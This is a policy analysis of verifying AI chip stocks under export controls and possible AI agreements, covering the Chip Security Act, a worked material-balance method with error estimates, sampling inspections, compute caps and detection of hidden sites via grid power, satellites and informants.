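The US Congress has been considering whether to require location checks for exported chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, quotes the main provisions of the committee's version in the critique *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

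Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for the advanced chips the bill covers when companies export them, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country. As far as practicable, the mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether a chip had gone illegally to a "destination of concern". Commerce could choose among several kinds, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, statements by companies, and signal-delay checks. By the same deadline, it would have to issue a rule requiring reports to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, or when there was evidence of tampering.

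Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and then up to two more to require them, if it chose to. If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic rules would be due by December 2027, and the stronger ones might not come until the end of 2030. The 2025 version of the bill gave Commerce 180 days for the basic rules. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, which would give an owner time to prepare. The Super Micro case supports that objection, since the replicas were allegedly in place before the inspectors arrived.

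The chip industry opposes the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that the reaction of Nvidia's staff in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

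Foster's account is second-hand, but it fits Nvidia's public statements about developing location software, so "infeasible" looks like an exaggeration. "Untested" is fairer, because a prototype that works for a cooperative owner has not been shown to resist a determined smuggler. It is also much easier to make a chip respond to a message than to make its response hard to fake.

In November 2026 negotiators were considering adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China that committee members wanted in the defence package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, did not say whether the Chip Security Act was among them. The act was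 still not law in early December.

If it passes, classified sites abroad will be an early difficulty. Suppose an allied defence ministry buys 5,000 American accelerators and installs them on a disconnected network. They will not respond to a landmark server, so Commerce would have to accept audits or written statements instead. Without an arrangement like that, the reporting rule would treat the ally's accelerators much like smuggled ones, because the mechanism would have failed to confirm the location of either.

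The act would also cover only exports. The Pentagon's domestic accelerators would need no security mechanism, so China would learn nothing from the act about the size of the American military's stock. The most useful clause for an AI agreement may be the one that allows Commerce to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. The record is optional in the committee's version, but Rehman wants to make it compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty.

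## A worked balance for an excluded stock

A rival can estimate how many accelerators a country keeps out of sight without entering a single closed site. It adds up everything the country should have and subtracts what inspectors have counted. This is close to a nuclear material balance, except that nobody measures the closed stock, which comes out as the remainder:

uninspected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − verified destruction − counted inspected stock

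The opening stock is every accelerator in the country on the first day, including those the military holds. The last term is what inspectors find at open sites at the end of the period. The remainder includes the chips at closed military sites, but also any in hidden data centres or forgotten crates and any smuggled abroad.

The formula does not include declared transfers. If a state moves 10,000 accelerators from an open site to a closed one, the counted stock falls by 10,000 and the remainder rises by 10,000, whether or not the state reports the move. The rival uses the declarations in the next step, when it compares the remainder with the excluded stock the state declares.

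### An invented country

Take a country that neither imports nor exports chips. It says it had 50,000 accelerators at closed sites when the accounting began and has since moved in another 10,000, so its declared excluded stock is 60,000.

| Item | Accelerators |
| --- | --- |
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 |
| Production | +500,000 |
| Verified destruction | −50,000 |
| Counted at inspected sites | −1,380,000 |
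| Uninspected remainder | 70,000 |
| Declared excluded stock | 60,000 |
| Gap | 10,000 |

It is tempting to conclude that the state is hiding 10,000 accelerators. But someone had to estimate the opening stock, and factories make mistakes in their records too. Suppose the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, is 20,000 for the opening stock and 2,500 for production, and that the other two figures are exact. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

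√(20,000² + 2,500²) ≈ 20,200

The gap is only half of that. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an honest state would show a gap of 10,000 or more in about three balances out of ten. A small gap is also weak evidence of honesty, because a state hiding 30,000 accelerators would still show a gap of 10,000 or less about one time in six.

A rival that wants an upper limit should therefore calculate it from the remainder and its standard error, and ignore the declaration. To get a figure that would be too low only 5% of the time, it adds 1.645 standard errors to 70,000, which gives about 103,000, or 43,000 more than the state declares.

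Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the opening stock. A perfect count of production would reduce the combined error by less than 1%, whereas halving the error in the opening stock would lower the ceiling to about 87,000. Inspectors with a limited budget should spend it on old sales records before they put more people in factories.

### The second year is easier

The error in the opening stock stays the same. If the first estimate was 15,000 too high, every later remainder will also be 15,000 too high, so the error cancels out when a rival calculates the change from one year to the next.

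Suppose that in the second year the country again makes 500,000 accelerators and destroys 50,000, and that the counted stock grows by 435,000. The remainder then grows by 15,000. If the state declared only 5,000 transfers into closed sites that year, 10,000 accelerators are unexplained. This gap is the same size as before, but it is now four standard errors, because the only uncertainty is the standard error of 2,500 in that year's production. An honest state would show a gap this large by chance about once in 30,000 balances. Innocent mistakes are more likely than that in practice, since a factory might report a batch twice, but the rival would have good reason to demand an explanation.

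The comparison does not cover accelerators that the state hid before the first day and never moved. It also depends on production errors being independent from year to year. Independent errors of 2,500 a year would combine to about 7,900 after ten years. If a factory made the same mistake every year, the errors would add up to 25,000, more than the opening error.

### Testing the counted stock

The balance treats the 1,380,000 accelerators at inspected sites as real and present. Inspectors cannot test them all, so they test a random sample. If a share *p* of the listed accelerators is missing or fake, and inspectors test *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

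1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of the accelerators are missing, testing a random sample of 300 gives inspectors about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If 0.1% are missing, the chance falls to about 26%, and inspectors would need about 3,000 tests to get back to 95%. The size of the stock hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

In the invented country, 1% of the inspected stock is 13,800 accelerators. A clean sample of 300 could therefore miss the removal of nearly 13,800, more than the gap that started the argument. A cautious rival could add them to its ceiling, which would rise to about 117,000, although both errors are unlikely to be at their worst together. After 3,000 clean tests, the rival would need to add only about 1,400. At ten minutes each, those tests would take 500 hours, which seems like little work compared with reconstructing the opening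 stock.

Inspectors are much more likely to find replicas kept in one place if they spread their tests across the whole stock. Suppose the stock is in 100 halls of equal size, and one hall contains only replicas. Inspectors who choose three halls at random and test 100 accelerators in each have a 3% chance of picking that hall. If they test three accelerators in every hall, they are certain to find a replica. The second plan uses the same 300 tests but requires 100 visits instead of three, so a government that pays for travel will be tempted to choose the first. The alleged Super Micro scheme, which involved thousands of replicas in a buyer's warehouses, is a reason to choose the second anyway.

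Inspectors also have to carry out the inventories. The United States requires serial-number inventories of some sensitive equipment it has given Ukraine, such as shoulder-fired missiles and night-vision devices. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that, as of June 2023, these inventories were overdue for about $1.0 billion of the $1.7 billion of equipment, or 59% by value. There were few staff, and they could not move freely in a war zone. The inspector general did not examine whether any equipment had been diverted, and an overdue inventory is not evidence of diversion.

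The remainder includes accelerators that inspectors have not yet reached as well as hidden ones. If inspectors in the invented country ran late and had not yet counted 5% of the stock at open sites, the remainder would rise from 70,000 to 139,000, even though nobody had done anything wrong. An agreement therefore needs a deadline for each count and enough staff to meet it.

### How large the real errors are

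The errors of 2% and 0.5% are for a case in which manufacturers and owners have disclosed their records. Outsiders' estimates from public evidence have much larger errors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and news coverage. Most of its 90% ranges run from about two thirds of the central figure to one and a half times that figure.

The Nvidia estimates are the most reliable. The table behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives about 791,000 H100s and H200s for the third quarter of 2024, with a 90% range of 676,000 to 930,000, or a standard error of roughly 10%. An error of this size on the opening stock would raise the invented country's ceiling from 103,000 to about 235,000, making the balance nearly useless for checking a declaration of 60,000.

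The usual world total of 20.2 million is measured in H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten give it as a number of chips. The unit is clear from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which puts sales up to the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of these, or 78%, to owners. Physical counts can be very different. For example, the 358,000 small Google chips of one model sold in the third quarter of 2024 amount to only 71,000 H100-equivalents. Comparing a number of smuggled chips with the world total therefore gives only a rough share.

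The total is also out of date. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025 and expected similar growth in 2026, which would bring it to about 60 million by the end of the year. That may be slightly high, since Epoch AI has found that the capacity added each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At either rate, most of the world's AI computing capacity is less than two years old, so an agreement signed soon could use fairly recent sales records.

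Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a traced owner at the end of 2025, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out smuggled chips and sellers' unsold stock. It assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. This is the right choice for a balance, because inspectors might otherwise count a chip under both its owner and its user.

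Inspectors may know who owns an accelerator without knowing which building it is in. Epoch AI also keeps a list of large data centres and their locations, but it covers only a minority of the world's AI computing capacity. Inspectors would need locations for the rest before they could count the accelerators there.

Delays between sale and installation add another large error. If chips take three months to come into use, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, or about 12 million if they take six months. The other 4 to 8 million were in warehouses, on lorries or in half-finished halls. A balance that compared factory output only with chips in working data centres would include all of them in the remainder.

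### Production, imports and scrap

For most countries, the import figure would matter more than production, because most leading accelerators come from TSMC's factories. Customs records can help estimate imports. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes an estimate based on such records that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

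China is the difficult case because much of its production is domestic and poorly documented. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's roughly 6 million. A 10% error in that estimate would be 150,000 chips, two and a half times the excluded stock in the invented country. Older figures are no more certain. Epoch AI gives a range of 6,250 to 25,000 chips for one Huawei model in each of the first three quarters of 2024, and warns readers not to take it too literally.

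The other parts of China's total are uncertain too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, including capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggled chips account for a good part of that uncertainty, since Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates them at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. An excluded stock of 60,000 H100s would be too small to detect within a range 3 million wide. A balance for China would be of little use without Chinese factory records, even if other countries kept careful records of their own.

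The figure for destruction looks small but could become large. Epoch AI puts a chip's typical life at three to six years. A steady stock of 1,000,000 accelerators with a four-year life would retire 250,000 a year, while only about 4,500 a year would fail at the 0.45% rate from the Illinois study. An owner who reports destroying 50,000 in a year is therefore mostly scrapping machines that still work, and has a reason to sell some of them instead. So only certified destruction should count in the formula, and anything else stays in the remainder.

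### Replacing old chips with new ones

The military's total computing power can still increase under a cap on the number of chips, because newer chips are more powerful. If the invented country's military is at its limit with 60,000 H100s and replaces 20,000 a year with B200s, after three years it will have 138,000 H100-equivalents without breaking any rule.

The growth comes mainly from replacing machines that still work. At the Illinois rate, about 270 of the 60,000 H100s would fail each year, and replacing them with B200s would add only about 350 H100-equivalents. An agreement could freely allow replacements of equal capacity, so that the military could exchange its 270 failed H100s for 117 B200s.

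A cap on the number of chips would also be hard to negotiate between countries with different chips. By Somala and Bye's figures, Huawei's best chip of 2026 has half the capacity of an H100, and Nvidia's B300 has about seven times the capacity of Huawei's chip. If both sides had 60,000 of their own best chips, the American stock would be worth about 210,000 H100-equivalents and the Chinese stock 30,000, so China would have little reason to accept the cap as equal.

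A cap in H100-equivalents solves both problems, but the parties have to agree on a conversion. Huawei is redesigning its chips to do better at low-precision arithmetic, which AI developers increasingly use, so a conversion based on 16-bit speed could undercount those chips. Memory and the links between chips also matter. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. A military that kept its H100-equivalents constant but followed the market in its choice of chips could have run nearly 1.8 times as much agent work at the end of that year as at the start.

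The third option is to limit what enters the excluded stock each year. The table compares all three options for a military that starts with 60,000 H100s and buys B200s for three years.

| Cap | Highest capacity after three years, in H100-equivalents | Main source of error in checking it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60,000 accelerators | 138,000 | Opening stock |
| 60,000 H100-equivalents | 60,000 | Opening stock and its mix of models |
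| 10,000 H100-equivalents entering each year | 90,000 | Each year's production |

The yearly limit allows some growth but is much easier to check than a stock cap, because the error in the opening figure cancels out. In the invented country, a rival's estimate would have to exceed a stock cap by about 40,000 accelerators for the excess to reach two standard errors. For a yearly limit, an excess of 5,000 would be enough.

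The limit should apply to every accelerator that enters the military's stock, with no credit for those that leave. If the military could subtract each old accelerator it handed back, it could keep replacing its stock one for one with more powerful models, and a limit on numbers would again fail to restrain capacity. Giving no credit would make it difficult for a military to renew an ageing stock. Replacing 60,000 H100s over five years with machines of equal capacity would use 12,000 H100-equivalents a year, more than the limit in the table allows.

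A yearly limit alone would also let a state keep whatever it had hidden before the agreement began. The best arrangement is probably a yearly limit in H100-equivalents that inspectors can test, backed by a cap on the total. The cap would be harder to enforce, but a government caught exceeding it could not claim to have obeyed the agreement.

### Hidden sites and electricity

If the balance leaves 10,000 accelerators unexplained, the next step is to look for them. One way is to check the electricity grid, since running accelerators need power. Apart from small losses, the power entering a line should equal the power that customers' meters record, so a shortfall in the metered total suggests that someone is drawing unmetered power.

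Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, worked out how small a hidden site such monitoring could reveal in the United States. The smallest case is 16 H100s, the threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The chips and their servers draw about 16 kW, and cooling raises the total to about 26 kW, roughly the draw of 20 American homes. A typical local supply line carries about 6 MW on three wires, so the site adds roughly 1% to the load on one wire at peak times.

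The monitors where these lines leave a substation are usually accurate to between 6 and 18 kW, so a load of 26 kW is just large enough to notice. The bigger difficulty is other customers, whose ordinary equipment causes jumps of 30 to 53 kW during the day on a meter carrying about 1 MW. At night there is less background noise, and the jump when the site switches on is seven or eight times as large as that noise.

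Utilities have found loads of this size before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh a year. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power in its lines with the power recorded by its customers' meters and cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kW, about as much as 16 H100s.

A site whose operator pays the electricity bill can be detected because it draws power steadily all night. Of 796 measured buildings that used more than 50 kW on average, only six had a load nearly as steady as an AI cluster's. A careful operator would therefore put the site behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the hidden site, and counts about 235,000 American sites that could conceal 16 H100s.

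Inspectors would then have to visit hosts at random, and they would need fewer visits to detect a large scheme than a small one. A training run of 10^26 operations would need about 131 of these hidden sites, and about 2,650 visits a year for two years would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A run a tenth as large would need only 13 sites, so the same chance of detection would take about 24,000 visits a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 that the US workplace safety agency makes. By the same method, detecting a scheme with 10,000 hidden H100s spread over 625 sites would take about 560 visits a year.

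Whether a 95% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating depends on what the government hopes to gain. Parshall uses a standard result from inspection theory, that a rational government cheats only if its chance of being caught is below gain ÷ (gain + penalty). If it values success at nine times the penalty, deterring it takes at least a 90% chance of detection. A government that expects a decisive military advantage might cheat even if the chance of being caught were higher.

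All of this works much better for finding a private company's hidden chips than a government's. Parshall assumes trustworthy readings and leaves out sites that generate their own power. In a dispute between states, the suspected state controls the utility and the meters. The excluded sites are also ideal places to hide accelerators, because inspectors may not enter them. Under the one-fifth rule, a military base that draws 100 MW could conceal 20 MW of accelerators, or about 12,500 H100s, which would be enough to account for the whole gap in the example.

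### What satellites and spies can add

Satellites can detect data centres without anyone's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they do so reliably above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A hall of that size needs only about 2,000 square metres, but it is recognisable by its large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which are rare on small buildings. The rooftop equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with nothing distinctive outside.

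The 10 MW limit comes from a single public study, in which a computer program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. But nobody in the test was trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if their owners took enough trouble. The invented country's missing 10,000 would be right at the limit if they were all in one hall, but splitting them among ten would put each hall well below it.

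Satellite images are more useful when the rival already knows where a closed site is. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia could supply up to 286 MW to its AI computers. A rival could make a similar estimate for a military hall, which would give an upper limit on the number of accelerators running there.

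An estimate based on power supply would be imprecise because, on Parshall's figures, cooling adds 30% to 110% to the power that the servers use. A hall with a 100 MW supply might therefore run as few as 48,000 H100s or as many as 77,000. The rival could not distinguish the 60,000 that the state declares from the 70,000 in the balance, and it would also have to guess which chip model the hall contained.

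That leaves human sources. People have to install and repair hidden accelerators, and each extra person might reveal them. Parshall estimates that 16 accelerators need about one visit from a technician each year, so 10,000 would need about 625 visits. If the accelerators were spread over hundreds of ordinary businesses, electricians, network engineers and the hosts' own staff might all notice something odd. If they were in a single hall on a military base, they would need two or three repairs each working day, which a few technicians with security clearances could handle.

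Interviews, whistleblower rewards and grid data would therefore work best against a scheme that used civilian buildings. A defector or an intercepted message could still reveal one that used military buildings, and a single confirmed serial number might be more useful than another year of balances. But a rival should not lower its ceiling from 103,000 to the declared 60,000 just because it finds no such evidence, since a small, well-guarded hall would probably produce none.
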